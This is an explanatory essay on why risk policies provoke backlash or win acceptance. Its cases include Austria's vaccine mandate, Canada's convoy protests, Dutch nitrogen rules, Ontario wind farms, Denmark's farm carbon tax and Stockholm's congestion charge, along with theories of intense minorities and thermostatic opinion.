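Austria went further than any other European country when its government announced a vaccine mandate for all adults in November 2021. *An Overview of Strategies to Improve Vaccination Compliance* notes that Italy and Greece applied theirs only above the ages of 50 and 60, respectively. Austria's parliament approved the law by a large majority in January 2022, and it took effect in February, with fines of up to €3,600. On 9 March, a week before police checks were due to start, the government suspended the law, saying that Omicron had made it disproportionate. Parliament repealed it that summer, and nobody paid a fine.

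*Determinants of COVID-19 vaccine fatigue* attributes the withdrawal of Austria's mandate to growing polarisation over the issue. The mandate does not seem to have raised vaccination much. *Effectiveness of COVID-19 Vaccination Mandates and Incentives in Europe* reports that daily doses in Austria kept falling, but the law was never enforced, so this is weak evidence of what fines would have done. The far-right Freedom Party, which had led the opposition to the mandate in parliament, came first in the 2024 election. It also campaigned on immigration and the cost of living, so how much the mandate contributed to that result is unknown.

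In Canada, a narrower rule set off the protests. From 15 January 2022, unvaccinated Canadian lorry drivers returning from the United States had to test and quarantine. Most cross-border drivers were already vaccinated, but a convoy of lorries reached Ottawa at the end of the month, and protesters occupied the streets around parliament for about three weeks. Others blocked the Ambassador Bridge, the busiest crossing to the United States. By then the protesters wanted an end to all pandemic restrictions. Several provinces dropped their vaccine certificates during the protests or soon afterwards, when the Omicron wave was also receding.

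On 14 February Justin Trudeau's government invoked the Emergencies Act, for the first time since parliament passed it in 1988. The emergency powers let police clear the protest zones and banks freeze participants' accounts without a court order. The government gave up the powers nine days later. A public inquiry led by a judge, Paul Rouleau, concluded in 2023 that the government had met the legal threshold, though Rouleau reached that view reluctantly. In January 2024 the Federal Court disagreed, holding that the decision was unreasonable and had violated the constitutional rights to free expression and to protection against unreasonable search. The Federal Court of Appeal upheld that ruling in January 2026. A rule affecting a few thousand drivers had thus led the government to use emergency powers in a way two courts found unlawful, which gave the convoy's supporters a second grievance with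 better legal support than the first.

### Laws that outlasted the emergency

American opponents of pandemic rules also tried to limit the powers used to make them. By September 2021, Kaiser Health News had counted at least 26 states with new laws that permanently weakened the authority of health officials. In Ohio, the Republican legislature overrode a Republican governor's veto to give itself the power to cancel health orders. These laws apply to future diseases too, however severe, so a government that loses a dispute over one rule may be unable to make others.

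CIDRAP's *COVID fueled surge in state vaccine legislation, research suggests* reports that nearly one in ten of the antivaccine bills the researchers tracked became law. Republicans and Democrats still differed after the researchers accounted for which party controlled the legislature or the governor's office.

The dispute spread to childhood vaccines, which most families had long accepted. According to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the share of kindergartners with an exemption from at least one required vaccine rose from 2.5% in the 2019–20 school year to 3.6% in 2024–25, while their measles vaccination rate fell from about 95% to 92.5%. In September 2025 Florida's surgeon general, Joseph Ladapo, announced a plan to end every school vaccine requirement in the state, although the health department could remove only some of them without the legislature.

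The COVID-19 mandates may well have contributed to the rise in exemptions, but exemptions were already rising slowly before 2020. Idaho has the highest rate, above 15%, and its governor barred state agencies from requiring proof of COVID-19 vaccination in April 2021. Florida banned vaccine certificates the same year. Residents of both states lived under some federal rules, such as the mandate for health workers, and heard a great deal about others that courts blocked. But their own states had compelled them to do very little, so they were responding largely to a national argument.

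### Dissent, deaths and party

The political scientists Stephen Macedo and Frances Lee argue in *In Covid's Wake* (2025) that officials caused much of the distrust themselves. In documents written before the pandemic, planners had doubted that closing schools and businesses would do much good and had warned of the harm it could cause. Macedo and Lee say that governments set these doubts aside in early 2020 and treated people who raised them as dangerous. Their best-known example is the Great Barrington Declaration of October 2020, in which three scientists proposed protecting the vulnerable and letting others live normally. The head of the National Institutes of Health privately called for a swift and devastating rebuttal.

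Bardosh, de Figueiredo and colleagues (2022), in *The unintended consequences of COVID-19 vaccine policy*, made a similar case against vaccine mandates and certificates, predicting that they would provoke resistance and erode trust. In *COVID vaccine mandates in Canada were a mistake*, Bardosh (2022) later recalled releasing the first draft, which listed 12 possible harms, just as the convoy set off. These harms were hypotheses, and the uptake studies count against any claim that certificates generally reduced first doses. The prediction about trust has better support, though mostly from surveys like the German ones.

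Overruling a minority of experts can do damage when the minority turns out to be right. *Expertise, Disagreement, and Trust in Vaccine Science and Policy* gives the example of a dengue vaccine that some countries introduced between 2015 and 2017, although at least one group of experts had warned of its risks. The harm they foresaw occurred, and trust in vaccines generally collapsed in the affected communities. The Great Barrington case is less clear. Two months before the first COVID-19 vaccines became available, the declaration proposed letting the virus spread among low-risk people, and its critics had good grounds for expecting many avoidable deaths.

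Defenders of mandates mainly reply to critics that the rules saved lives. HealthDay's *State-Level COVID-19 Restrictions Helped Save Lives* reports work by the economist Christopher Ruhm, who compared excess deaths across American states from 2020 to 2022. Ruhm estimated that if every state had matched the ten most restrictive, there would have been roughly 118,000 to 248,000 fewer excess deaths, a reduction of 10 to 21%. States with mask and vaccine mandates had fewer deaths, and states that banned such mandates had more. Limits on activity mostly showed no link with deaths, which is consistent with Macedo and Lee's doubts about closures. The comparison cannot fully isolate the effect of mandates, because states with mandates also had more residents who would have taken precautions anyway.

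Macedo and Lee themselves found that death rates in Republican and Democratic states diverged only once vaccines were available. That fits the other common reply, that partisanship explains much of the distrust. Republicans had grown warier of the vaccine than Democrats by early 2021, before most mandates existed. Both explanations can be true, because a mandate gives politicians something definite to oppose, and voters who trust those politicians may then come to associate the vaccine itself with the other party. A 2026 paper, *How Partisan Policies Can Shape Health Behaviors*, reports that vaccination rose after governors banned proof-of-vaccination rules by executive order. Perhaps some people were more willing to get vaccinated once nobody could make them, or once a governor they trusted had taken their side.

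## Intense minorities and shallow majorities: Dutch farmers and nitrogen rules

The lorry drivers who set off the occupation of Ottawa were a tiny part of Canada's population, but a small group can beat a much larger one if its members care far more about the outcome. The Netherlands has about 50,000 farms and 18 million people. In 2022, when its government announced steep cuts in nitrogen pollution, farmers blocked motorways with their tractors. Within a year, a party founded to represent them had come first in elections in every province.

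### When a minority is worth more votes

Suppose that 70% of voters favour a rule, 10% oppose it and the rest have no view. Half of the opponents would switch their vote over the rule, but only 5% of the supporters would. The opponents who would switch make up 5% of all voters and the supporters who would switch make up 3.5%, so a politician who wants to win does better by siding with the opponents, although supporters outnumber them seven to one.

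In general, a politician gains by siding with a minority when the minority's share of voters times the chance that its members will switch their votes is greater than the same product for the majority. Small changes in any of these four numbers can reverse the result.

| Case | Votes the minority decides | Votes the majority decides | Better side for the politician |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 10% × 0.5 = 5.0% | 70% × 0.05 = 3.5% | Minority |
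| Smaller minority | 6% × 0.5 = 3.0% | 70% × 0.05 = 3.5% | Majority |
| Less committed minority | 10% × 0.3 = 3.0% | 70% × 0.05 = 3.5% | Majority |
| Majority that cares more | 10% × 0.5 = 5.0% | 70% × 0.08 = 5.6% | Majority |

The last case matters most for risk policy. Support stays at 70%, and the majority wins because a few more of its members are now willing to change their vote over the issue. The rule is a simplification, since it ignores campaign money and counts votes in safe and marginal seats equally.

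### Where the idea comes from

In *A Preface to Democratic Theory* (1956), the political scientist Robert Dahl asked whether a majority that hardly cares should overrule a minority that cares a great deal. He concluded that no constitutional or procedural rule could settle the matter. The US Senate, for example, protects people who live in small states, whether or not they feel strongly about the issue.

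The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why the smaller group is often better organised as well. Imagine a pollution rule that costs 10,000 farmers €50,000 each and is worth €60 to each of 10 million other people. The rule brings €600 million in benefits for €500 million in costs. But few people will give up a Saturday to campaign for €60 when they will get it whether they help or not, while a farmer who stands to lose €50,000 has a strong reason to campaign. The political scientist Shep Melnick makes a related point about environmental law, where each citizen gains only a little from clean air and the costs fall heavily on a small number of companies.

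James Q. Wilson built a theory of regulation on this difference. According to Contemporary Thinkers' *The Politics of Regulation*, a guide to his 1980 book of that name, he thought economists were misguided in claiming that industries capture their regulators, and he sent students into government agencies in the late 1970s to test the claim. Wilson classified policies by whether their costs and their benefits each fall on a few people or on many. The examples in Stanford GSB's teaching slide *Wilson/Lowi typology and examples* (2001) include river and harbour works, which benefit a few places at everyone's expense, and closing tax loopholes, which benefits everyone at the expense of a few. Wilson called the politics of measures like closing loopholes "entrepreneurial", because they seldom pass unless somebody campaigns for them, often after a scandal or disaster. Most risk policy that regulates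 a single industry is in the same category.

The political scientist Seth Hill turned the idea into a formal theory of elections in *Frustrated Majorities* (2022). In the theory, candidates want only to win votes. They know what voters prefer but not how much they care, so they look for actions that take money or effort, such as donating or driving a tractor to the capital. When they see such actions, they sometimes side with the minority even though they know most people disagree with it. Hill tested the theory on several American issues, including embryonic stem cell research. He measured intensity in different ways, such as how strongly people agreed with a statement and which problem they called the most important.

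In *Frustrated Majorities*, a review of Hill's book, Goidel, Davis and Gaddie (2023) doubt that candidates know voters' positions as well as Hill assumes, since politicians often misjudge them. They also ask whether anyone can measure intensity well enough to predict which majorities will lose, rather than only explain the losses afterwards. In his *Response to Kirby Goidel, Nicholas T. Davis, and Keith Gaddie's Review*, Hill replies that candidates would sometimes choose the minority even if they fully knew voters' positions and intensity, so his result does not depend on what they don't know. The question about prediction remains open, and it is the more serious of the two objections for a government trying to judge a policy in advance.

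Hill also argues that frustrating a majority can sometimes leave voters better off overall, because the minority gains more than the majority loses. He accepts that this is less likely when the minority's methods harm other people, as when protests turn violent.

### Senators close to an election

In April 2013, four months after a gunman killed 20 children and six staff at Sandy Hook Elementary School, the US Senate failed to pass wider background checks on gun buyers, though about 90% of Americans supported them. In *The Tyranny of the Single Minded* (2019), Bouton, Conconi and colleagues looked for a general pattern behind such votes. Senators serve six-year terms, and a third of the seats come up for election every two years, so in any vote some senators are close to an election and others are not. If intense minorities have power, senators who disagree with such a minority should move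 towards its position as their election approaches.

The researchers examined votes on guns, the environment and abortion from lists kept by campaign groups. All three issues are low priorities for most people. In Gallup surveys in 2017, fewer than 2% of Americans called gun control the country's most important problem, fewer than 3% named the environment and fewer than 0.5% named abortion.

On guns, the intense minority opposes controls. Democratic senators were 7 to 10 percentage points more likely to vote with that minority in the last two years of their terms, while Republicans, who mostly agreed with it already, did not change. On the environment, the intense minority wants stricter rules, and Republicans were 1.3 to 2.2 points more likely to vote with it in those last two years. Neither party shifted on abortion, where each side has an intense minority of similar size. On guns and the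 environment, senators who were retiring or held safe seats did not shift. Nor did senators from states where the minority was so small that they could ignore it, or so large that they had to vote with it throughout their terms.

The shift on guns is substantial, at about a fifth of the 42-point gap between the parties. The environmental shift is only about a twentieth of a 38-point gap, so it matters mainly in close votes. Senators moving towards the centre before an election could explain the environmental result but not the gun result, because most Americans favour tighter gun laws and the Democrats were moving away from that majority. Money is also an unlikely explanation, because lobbying on guns amounted to about 2% of what the finance and insurance industries spent.

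The environmental result also shows that an intense minority can push for regulation. Such minorities can help or hinder a government that wants to reduce a risk, depending on which side the single-issue voters support.

### Ontario's wind farms

In 2009 the Liberal government of Ontario, Canada, passed the Green Energy Act, which offered wind developers long contracts at a good price and stopped municipalities from refusing turbines. In a 2010 poll, 90% of respondents supported wind energy in their region. But more than 50 groups formed to oppose it, and 78 municipalities passed resolutions against turbines, although these had no legal effect.

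Stokes (2015), in *Electoral Backlash against Climate Policy*, measured how much the turbines reduced the Liberal vote in the 2011 provincial election. She studied the 26 of 107 electoral districts where developers had proposed wind farms. These contained 6,186 precincts, averaging about 350 voters each. By the election, 184 precincts had a proposed or running turbine, including 52 where one was already running.

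Stokes compared how the Liberal vote changed in precincts with and without turbines over the elections of 2003, 2007 and 2011. For example, if the Liberals lost 10 points in ordinary precincts and 15 where developers planned a turbine, the turbine's effect would be 5 points. She estimated that the Liberals lost 4 to 5 points where a turbine was proposed and 8 to 10 points where one was working. She could detect a loss up to 3 km away.

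Developers might have happened to choose places that were already turning against the Liberals, so Stokes made a second estimate using wind strength, which strongly predicts where developers build but should not otherwise affect votes. She matched 354 precincts near proposed turbines with 354 similar ones and found a Liberal loss of about 8 points. The same method found no significant difference in 2003, before the policy existed. Voters near turbines punished the federal Liberals much less, and since the federal party had no say in the policy, this suggests that voters knew whom to blame.

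Stokes estimates that the turbines cost the Liberals about 6,050 votes across the province, out of roughly 4.3 million. That may not have changed the result in any district. But the Liberals finished one seat short of a majority, and the press blamed the turbines. One newspaper columnist pointed out that ten of the 18 seats they lost were in rural districts where anti-wind groups had campaigned. In 2012 the government froze the programme. Stokes thinks local opposition was the likely cause, though people were also complaining about higher electricity bills. If she is right, the government abandoned a popular policy because it believed the policy had lost it votes, and it probably overestimated how many.

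Turbines do not always have this effect. In the United States, Democratic candidates gained votes where developers built them, possibly because landowners and local governments earned money from the projects and often had a say in approving them.

### Dutch nitrogen policy before 2022

The Netherlands has more livestock per hectare than any other large farming country in Europe. Ammonia from manure and nitrogen oxides from exhaust fumes settle on heaths, bogs and dunes, where the extra nitrogen helps grasses and nettles crowd out rarer plants. EU law requires governments to protect such places, known as Natura 2000 areas.

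Dutch governments had known about the nitrogen damage since the 1980s. Ammonia emissions fell sharply in the 1990s, but progress stalled after about 2010. In 2015 the EU ended its limits on milk production, and many Dutch dairy farmers borrowed money to enlarge their herds. That year the government also began to grant permits based on emission cuts it expected to make later.

In May 2019, the Council of State, the highest Dutch administrative court, ruled in a case brought by environmental groups that this system breached EU law. The ruling held up about 18,000 building and infrastructure projects, because construction also emits nitrogen. In Wilson's terms, the policy had dispersed benefits and concentrated costs. A court had forced it onto the agenda, so no party had needed to persuade voters that nitrogen was urgent.

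That autumn an MP from a governing party proposed halving the number of livestock. On 1 October 2019 more than 2,000 tractors drove to The Hague and caused over 1,000 km of traffic jams. The government lowered the daytime speed limit on motorways to 100 km/h to make room for building, and in 2021 parliament set nitrogen targets for 2035. But farmers still did not know how much each area would have to cut.

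### A map and a new party

The coalition that took office in January 2022 brought the main target forward to 2030 and promised about €24 billion for the countryside. On 10 June the nitrogen minister, Christianne van der Wal, published a map with a target for each area. Some areas had to cut emissions by 12%, many near nature reserves by 70%, and a few by 95%. Officials expected livestock numbers to fall by about 30%. Farmers could now see how much their areas had to cut, but the provinces had about a year to decide how.

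The years of delay made these targets much harsher. Halving emissions over 20 years means cutting 2.5 percentage points a year, and much of that could come from older farmers retiring without a successor. Halving them in eight years means cutting more than 6 points a year, which would also require cuts from mid-career farmers who still had loans to repay. Some of those loans had paid for the 2015 expansion, which government permits had allowed. These farmers had a reasonable complaint even if they accepted the science.

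About 40,000 people gathered in the village of Stroe on 22 June. In the following weeks, farmers blocked supermarket distribution centres and burned hay bales beside motorways, and some went to Van der Wal's home. In Friesland, a police officer fired at a tractor driven by a 16-year-old.

The farming journalist Caroline van der Plas and two partners founded the Farmer-Citizen Movement (BBB) in 2019. The party held one seat in parliament when it won about 19% of the vote in the provincial elections of 15 March 2023 and came first in all 12 provinces. It later took 16 of the 75 seats in the Senate, whose members the provinces elect.

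Farmers alone could not have given BBB its nearly 1.5 million votes. If each of the 50,000 farms had three adults who all voted for the party, they would have supplied 150,000 votes, or about a tenth. Most of its voters had no farm to lose. Many of them lived in the countryside and thought the national government neglected it. Others had lost trust in the government after scandals such as the false accusations of benefit fraud against thousands of parents.

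Invented figures show how much this sympathy can matter under the rule. Suppose that farming families are 2% of voters and have a 0.9 chance of basing their vote on the nitrogen plan, which gives the opponents 1.8% of all votes. Another 60% of voters favour the plan and have a 0.05 chance of basing their vote on it, which gives the supporters 3%. A politician should then back the plan. Now suppose that a further 20% of voters sympathise with the farmers and have a 0.1 chance of basing their vote on the plan. They add 2 points, which brings the opponents to 3.8%, so the politician should back down.

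The Christian Democrats, a governing party with many rural voters, had started to back down before the election. In August 2022 their leader, Wopke Hoekstra, said that the 2030 deadline was not sacred, and after heavy losses the following March the party asked its partners to renegotiate the nitrogen plans.

### BBB's decline

The cabinet fell in July 2023 over asylum policy. In the general election that November, BBB won only seven of the 150 seats, and its share of the vote fell to under 5%, from 19% eight months earlier. Geert Wilders's anti-immigration party came first, and a new party led by Pieter Omtzigt, a popular critic of the government, won 20 seats. General elections have a higher turnout and cover more issues, so BBB's two results are not strictly comparable, but the size of the fall suggests that most of its voters did not care deeply about nitrogen. They had been angry with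 the government, and other parties soon gave them another way to express that anger.

BBB nevertheless joined the next coalition in 2024 and took over the agriculture ministry. The new government scrapped most of the countryside fund but could not repeal the law behind the 2019 ruling. In January 2025, in a case brought by Greenpeace, a court in The Hague ordered the state to bring nitrogen below harmful levels in half of the nitrogen-sensitive nature area by the end of 2030. Building permits remained hard to get. The coalition collapsed that June, and BBB fell to four seats in the October election.

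### Nitrogen policy in 2026

The next cabinet, a centre-right minority led by Rob Jetten, agreed a new plan with a €20 billion budget in June 2026. Pascoe (2026) reports in *Dutch cabinet agrees plan to slash nitrogen pollution levels* that farmers must cut ammonia emissions by 42 to 46% from their 2019 level by 2035. The plan also puts restriction zones around vulnerable nature areas, 1,000 metres wide at the 15 worst affected and 500 metres wide at 85 others. Farms inside a zone must change their methods, keep fewer animals, move or close. If voluntary measures fall short, a compulsory cut in livestock will apply nationwide.

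According to Pascoe, emissions have fallen by 18% since 2019, or about 2.6 percentage points a year. Cutting the remaining 24 to 28 points over nine years would take about 3 points a year. So for the average farmer, the new plan is only slightly faster than the recent trend and much gentler than the 2022 plan. The burden falls mainly on farms inside the zones, and farmers cannot be sure which farms those are until the provinces draw the boundaries.

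Farm groups denounced the plan as devastating, but NL Times' *Dutch farmers denounce sweeping nitrogen emissions cuts* (2026) reports that business groups joined environmentalists in welcoming it. Seven years of blocked permits had badly hurt builders and people looking for homes, so farmers were no longer the only group with a lot to lose. In Wilson's terms, the benefits of cutting nitrogen had become more concentrated.

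The protests were smaller as well. During a debate in July, the mayor of The Hague allowed 20 tractors near parliament as a symbol, while police stopped others at the edge of the city and arrested five farmers (Gore-Langton, *Cabinet stands firm on nitrogen plans after heated debate*, 2026). The left-wing party PRO gave the cabinet a lower-house majority on condition that it did not weaken the plan. In October, four farm organisations proposed zones of only 250 metres, but the agriculture minister, Jaimi van Essen, rejected the proposal because he expected legal challenges (Darroch, *Van Essen dismisses farmers' alternative nitrogen emissions plan*, 2026).

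Van Essen presented the bill on 3 November. Provinces have until September 2028 to draw the zones, and farms inside them will eventually be limited to 1.5 cows per hectare. Gore-Langton (2026) reports in *Nitrogen law falls short for farmers but may help housebuilding* that the cabinet has set aside €9 billion for the farmers affected. LTO, the largest farmers' organisation, called the package "less bad on important points" but kept its fundamental objections. Greenpeace accused the cabinet of ignoring the 2025 court order. The bill still needs opposition votes.

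The plan may also need strengthening. In September, the government's environmental assessment agency found that the measures would just miss the 2035 target unless the number of animals farmers may keep is cut by an extra 5 to 10%. Van Essen called that cut a "no-go", according to Gore-Langton's *Farmers face livestock cuts as nitrogen plan falls short* (2026). If he keeps refusing it and the measures fall short, the next government may face the same choice with less time to meet the target.

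### Denmark's negotiated tax

Denmark produces a lot of pork and dairy, and about a quarter of its greenhouse gas emissions come from farming. In June 2024 its government agreed to introduce a carbon tax on agriculture, which IceNews' *Europe's first carbon tax on agriculture to be introduced by Denmark* (2024) describes as part of a historic deal to cut national emissions by 70%. The main farm lobby, the largest nature conservation society, industry, a food workers' union and the municipalities signed the deal, and a broad majority in parliament backed it that November.

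Farmers will pay 300 kroner (about €40) per tonne of emissions from 2030 and 750 kroner from 2035. Agrárszektor's *Nincs mese* (2024) notes that they will receive deductions. These cover 60% of average emissions, so the effective rates are 120 and 300 kroner. A dairy cow that emits 5.6 tonnes a year will cost its owner 672 kroner (about €90) in 2030 and 1,680 kroner (about €225) in 2035. The early revenue goes back to farming, and a separate fund pays landowners who turn fields into forest or wetland.

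No mass protest followed the Danish deal. Grimm's *Das Geheimnis effektiver Klimapolitik ist simpel*, a German article from August 2024, contrasts this with the large demonstrations in Germany that January, when the government tried to remove a tax break on farm diesel. Farmers were protesting in much of the EU at the time. The Danish deal gave farmers more than five years' notice and required none of them to close, and their lobby had helped write it.

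Negotiation alone cannot explain the calm in Denmark. New Zealand's government also spent years designing a farm emissions charge with farm groups, then changed the groups' proposal in 2022. Farmers protested, and a new government dropped the scheme in 2024. Danish farmers may have stayed calm because the tax was mild, because it was still six years away, or because the government kept to the agreed terms, but one case is not enough to tell which of these reasons mattered.

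The Danish government has kept the tax so far. Agrodigital's *Gobierno de Dinamarca* (2026) reports that the government's June 2026 pact included the tax and a ban on expanding pig farms. FarmingUK's *UK pork market exposed as Denmark plans major pig sector reforms* (2026) reports plans for more environmental taxes and welfare rules on pig production. Converting farmland is going slowly. Politiken's *Efter endnu en forsinkelse i landbruget misser regeringen Danmarks vigtigste klimamål* (2026) cites a green think tank's estimate that continued farming of climate-damaging fields will add as much as half a million tonnes to Danish emissions in 2030.

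In late November the Climate Council, the government's independent advisers, concluded that the agreement could fall 1.4 million tonnes short of the 2.2 million it should save in 2030. Jyllands-Posten's *Klimarådet foreslår færre husdyr for at nå klimamål i grøn trepart* (2026) reports that the council sees limited potential in technology and wants changes in livestock production, such as fewer or different animals. The council expects livestock to emit 6 million tonnes in 2030, so closing the gap through livestock alone would require cutting those emissions by almost a quarter. That cut is not far below the 30% fall in livestock numbers that Dutch officials expected from their plan in 2022.

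## How public opinion moves after a policy is adopted

Dutch farmers rebelled against nitrogen targets before the provinces had turned them into rules, and Danish farmers accepted a tax that starts in 2030. Both groups were responding to policies they had not yet lived with. Once a policy is in force, people may want less of it the more the government does, much as a thermostat turns off the heating when a room is warm. They may also come to accept a measure they opposed because living with it is easier than they expected. Opinion on the same policy can shift in either direction at different times.

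### The public as a thermostat

The political scientist Christopher Wlezien (1995), in *The Public as Thermostat*, wrote the first of these ideas as a subtraction:

R = P* − P

P is the current level of policy, and P* is the level the public would prefer, which Wlezien takes to be the preference of the middle voter. R, the relative preference, is how much more or less policy people want than they have now. Surveys that ask whether the government is doing too much or too little measure R, because people answer by comparing what they want with what they think they are getting. Wlezien assumes only that some voters want more than others, and says it would "border on the absurd" to suppose they have an exact level in mind.

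If the public's preferred level of policy (P*) stays the same and the government does more, public demand for further action (R) falls. Suppose a government can set a safety rule anywhere from 0 (no rule) to 100 (the strictest possible). Voters form five equal groups, which prefer 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100, so the middle voter wants 60. The government starts at 30 and tightens the rule twice.

| Period | Policy (P) | Preferred level (P*) | Relative preference (R) | Voters who want a stricter rule | Voters who want a looser rule |
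|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 60 | +30 | 80% | 20% |
| 2 | 50 | 60 | +10 | 60% | 40% |
| 3 | 70 | 60 | −10 | 40% | 60% |

The share who want a stricter rule halves, although no voter has changed their mind. By the third period, a newspaper could truthfully report that 60% of the country wants a looser rule. Yet if the government offered a choice between keeping the rule at 70 and going back to 30, the groups that prefer 60, 80 and 100 would all vote to keep it because 70 is closer to what they want, and repeal would lose 60% to 40%.

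R can also fall because P* falls. If the danger seemed to recede in the second period and the middle voter's preferred level dropped from 60 to 40, R would go from +10 to −10 without any change in the rule. Something like this happened with COVID-19 mandates once most people had been infected or vaccinated. Researchers cannot tell the two causes apart from a single survey question, so they need separate evidence about the level people prefer.

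### Tests on government spending

Wlezien tested the model on American federal spending because Congress sets budgets every year and surveys regularly ask whether the country spends too much, too little or about the right amount in particular areas. He subtracted the percentage who answered "too much" from the percentage who answered "too little" to get net support for more spending. He then compared yearly changes in net support with yearly changes in the inflation-adjusted amounts Congress approved from 1977 to 1991.

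Nobody can directly observe P*, the public's preferred level of policy, so Wlezien used proxies. For defence, he used the share of Americans who disliked the Soviet Union minus the share who liked it. For social programmes, he used people's expectations of the economy, since Americans tend to favour more social spending when they are optimistic.

Net support for defence spending fell by 2.7 points for every 1% that Congress added to the budget. When neither the budget nor feelings about the Soviet Union changed, net support rose by about 11.5 points a year. These figures imply that the defence budget had to grow by a little over 4% a year to keep net support steady. The estimates rest on only 15 yearly changes, but when Wlezien left out 1981 and 1982, the years of the largest increases, the effect of a 1% rise was still about 2.5 points.

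The public reacted far less to social spending than to defence. Wlezien found that people did not respond to the separate budgets for big cities, education, the environment or health, and responded only slightly to the welfare budget. A 1% increase in total spending on the five areas lowered net support by 0.18 points, a fifteenth of the figure for defence. His explanation is that news reports told people roughly whether social spending was going up or down, but seldom which programmes gained or lost. Better-educated people responded more to social spending, whereas the response to defence was similar at every level of education.

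Wlezien also found that when a growing Soviet threat made Americans want more defence spending, their support for social spending fell. The reverse did not happen. Support for a policy can therefore drop because another problem has become more urgent, even if the policy and the problem it addresses are unchanged.

People reacted to the decisions Congress made rather than to the money as agencies spent it. Most of the response on defence had already appeared in polls taken that December, a few months after the budget year began. People were responding to news of a policy before they could have felt much of its effect.

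Wlezien and Soroka later compared the United States with Britain and Canada. They found the thermostatic pattern in all three countries, though not for every kind of spending, and argue that it weakens in federal systems, where voters find it harder to tell which government is responsible. Their book *Degrees of Democracy* (2009) notes that, as far as they know, only these countries have long and directly comparable records of what the public wants spent on a range of policies. The model's best evidence therefore comes from three similar democracies and concerns budgets, while most risk policy consists of rules.

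### Where the model fits badly

The thermostatic response depends on voters noticing a policy. In the Niskanen Center's *How Does the Public Move Right When Policy Moves Left?* (2022), Stuart Soroka and Wlezien say that television and newspapers give a good signal of which way national policy is heading, and that the whole public picks it up, including people who follow politics little. That may be true of defence or welfare, but it is much less likely for a technical rule about chemical storage or bank reserves, which may never reach the news. The weak results for individual social programmes also suggest that many policies are too obscure to produce a response.

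Voters may also be reacting to the party in power. Gallup found that the share of Americans who wanted less immigration rose from 28% in 2020 to 55% in 2024, under Joe Biden, and fell to 30% in 2025, after Donald Trump returned to office. Policy changed a great deal in those years, which fits the thermostatic model. But the same swing would appear if people simply assumed that a Democratic president had let in too many immigrants and a Republican one had gone too far the other way. The political scientists Mary Layton Atkinson, James Stimson and colleagues have argued that voters infer policy from who governs on issues that divide the parties. On other issues, such as gay rights, American opinion moved in one direction for decades whichever party was in office. If Atkinson and her colleagues are right, voters who have grown tired of a governing party can turn against one of its rules even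 if few of them have noticed it.

The third difficulty is that budgets change by degrees, while many rules are all or nothing, such as a charge for driving into a city centre. Pollsters then ask whether people are for or against the measure, so a voter who would have liked a weaker version has no way to say so. After the rule takes effect, P stops changing, so the model predicts one fall in demand for action and no further change. It cannot predict whether people will get used to the rule or come to hate it.

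An ordinary thermostatic correction is roughly proportional to the change in policy, involves little anger, and fades once the government moves back towards what people want. A backlash is larger and angrier, and the anger may outlast the government's concessions, as it did in France. The two can overlap, because a correction that turns a majority against further action gives organised opponents a larger audience. Even without protests, a correction can lead to a government losing an election.

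### Stockholm's congestion charge

Economists had recommended for years that Stockholm charge drivers to enter the city center, but few voters or politicians had taken an interest. *The Stockholm congestion pricing syndrome* (Eliasson, 2014) describes how the city got a charge anyway. Before the 2002 election, its Social Democratic mayor clearly promised that there would be no road tolls. The Social Democrats then needed the Green Party's support to govern the country, and in return the Greens demanded a full-scale trial of a charge.

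The broken promise made the charge, already unpopular, even more so. Of press articles about it, 39% were negative and 3% were positive. Opponents were confident of winning a referendum and called for one. The Social Democrats quietly welcomed the idea because people could then vote for the party and against the charge. But the authorities scheduled the vote for September 2006, after the trial. According to ACCESS Magazine (2016), the centre-right parties formed an alliance for the 2006 national election and made opposition to the charge part of their joint platform.

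The trial began in January 2006. On weekdays, drivers paid €1 to €2, depending on the hour, each time they crossed the edge of the inner city, up to €6 a day. Traffic across the boundary dropped by about 22%, and queues shortened by 30 to 50%. The share of positive articles rose to 42%, and the share of negative ones fell to 22%. In the referendum, 53% voted to keep the charge. The centre-right won the election on the same day, but all the national parties had promised to respect the referendum result, so the new government brought the charge back in 2007.

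Surveys asked people in the Stockholm area how they would vote in a referendum on the charge. The table leaves out those who had no opinion. The figures to 2011 are Eliasson's, and the later ones come from the shares in the City of Stockholm's survey of residents about traffic and travel, *Medborgarenkät 2024 Trafik och resvanor i Stockholm*.

| Year | In favour | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 43% | Politicians have agreed on a trial |
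| 2005 | 34% | Shortly before the trial |
| 2006 | 53% | Four months into the trial |
| 2007 | 65% | Permanent charge in force |
| 2010 | 67% | |
| 2011 | 68% | |
| 2013 | 73% | |
| 2016 | 60% | After the city raised and extended the charge |
| 2020 | 61% | |
| 2024 | 65% | New question |

The surveys are not perfectly comparable. The 2004 to 2006 surveys covered the whole county, where support was about 3 points lower than in the city, and the 2024 survey asked whether the charge was a good or bad measure. These differences are small compared with the rise in support from 34% to 65% in two years.

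### Why people changed their minds

Eliasson's figures give little support to the usual explanation, that drivers came to support the charge because they saw the queues shrink. The share of people who thought the charge reduced congestion rose only a little in 2006 and not at all in 2007, when support for the charge rose another 12 points. By 2011 this belief had fallen back to roughly its 2004 level, while support stayed high. Even among people who said the charge had no effect, support more than tripled from its lowest point. Support also rose from 15% to 53% among the drivers who paid most often.

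People also underestimated how much they had cut their driving. Their answers implied that they had reduced their car trips across the boundary by 5 to 10%, although private trips had fallen by about 30%. They forgot that their opinions had changed, too. In the 2006 survey, 29% said they had become more positive about the charge that year, but in 2007 only 13% remembered doing so.

Eliasson offers several other explanations. Before the trial, people expected packed trains, jammed ring roads and technical failures, and they could not easily picture how they would rearrange their days. None of this turned out as badly as they had feared. But that can hardly explain why people who never paid the charge changed their minds by about as much as those who did. Part of the shift may be status quo bias, a preference for whatever already exists. People first saw the charge as a loss that outweighed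 the time they would save, but once it was in place, they feared losing the shorter queues.

Politics changed too. The referendum gave the charge the legitimacy it had lacked because of the broken promise, and the centre-right government then spent the revenue on a new bypass. Eliasson thinks the bypass mattered less for the money than as a signal to motorists, who had heard campaigners treat driving as a vice. By 2007 the issue had gone from a moral quarrel to a practical matter of traffic and finance. These explanations are hard to separate, since they all took effect within about two years. Eliasson does cite a useful comparison with Helsinki and Lyon, which had no charge. Attitudes there were much the same as in Stockholm before the trial, and the only factor that could explain why Stockholm's attitudes later differed was its years of experience with the charge.

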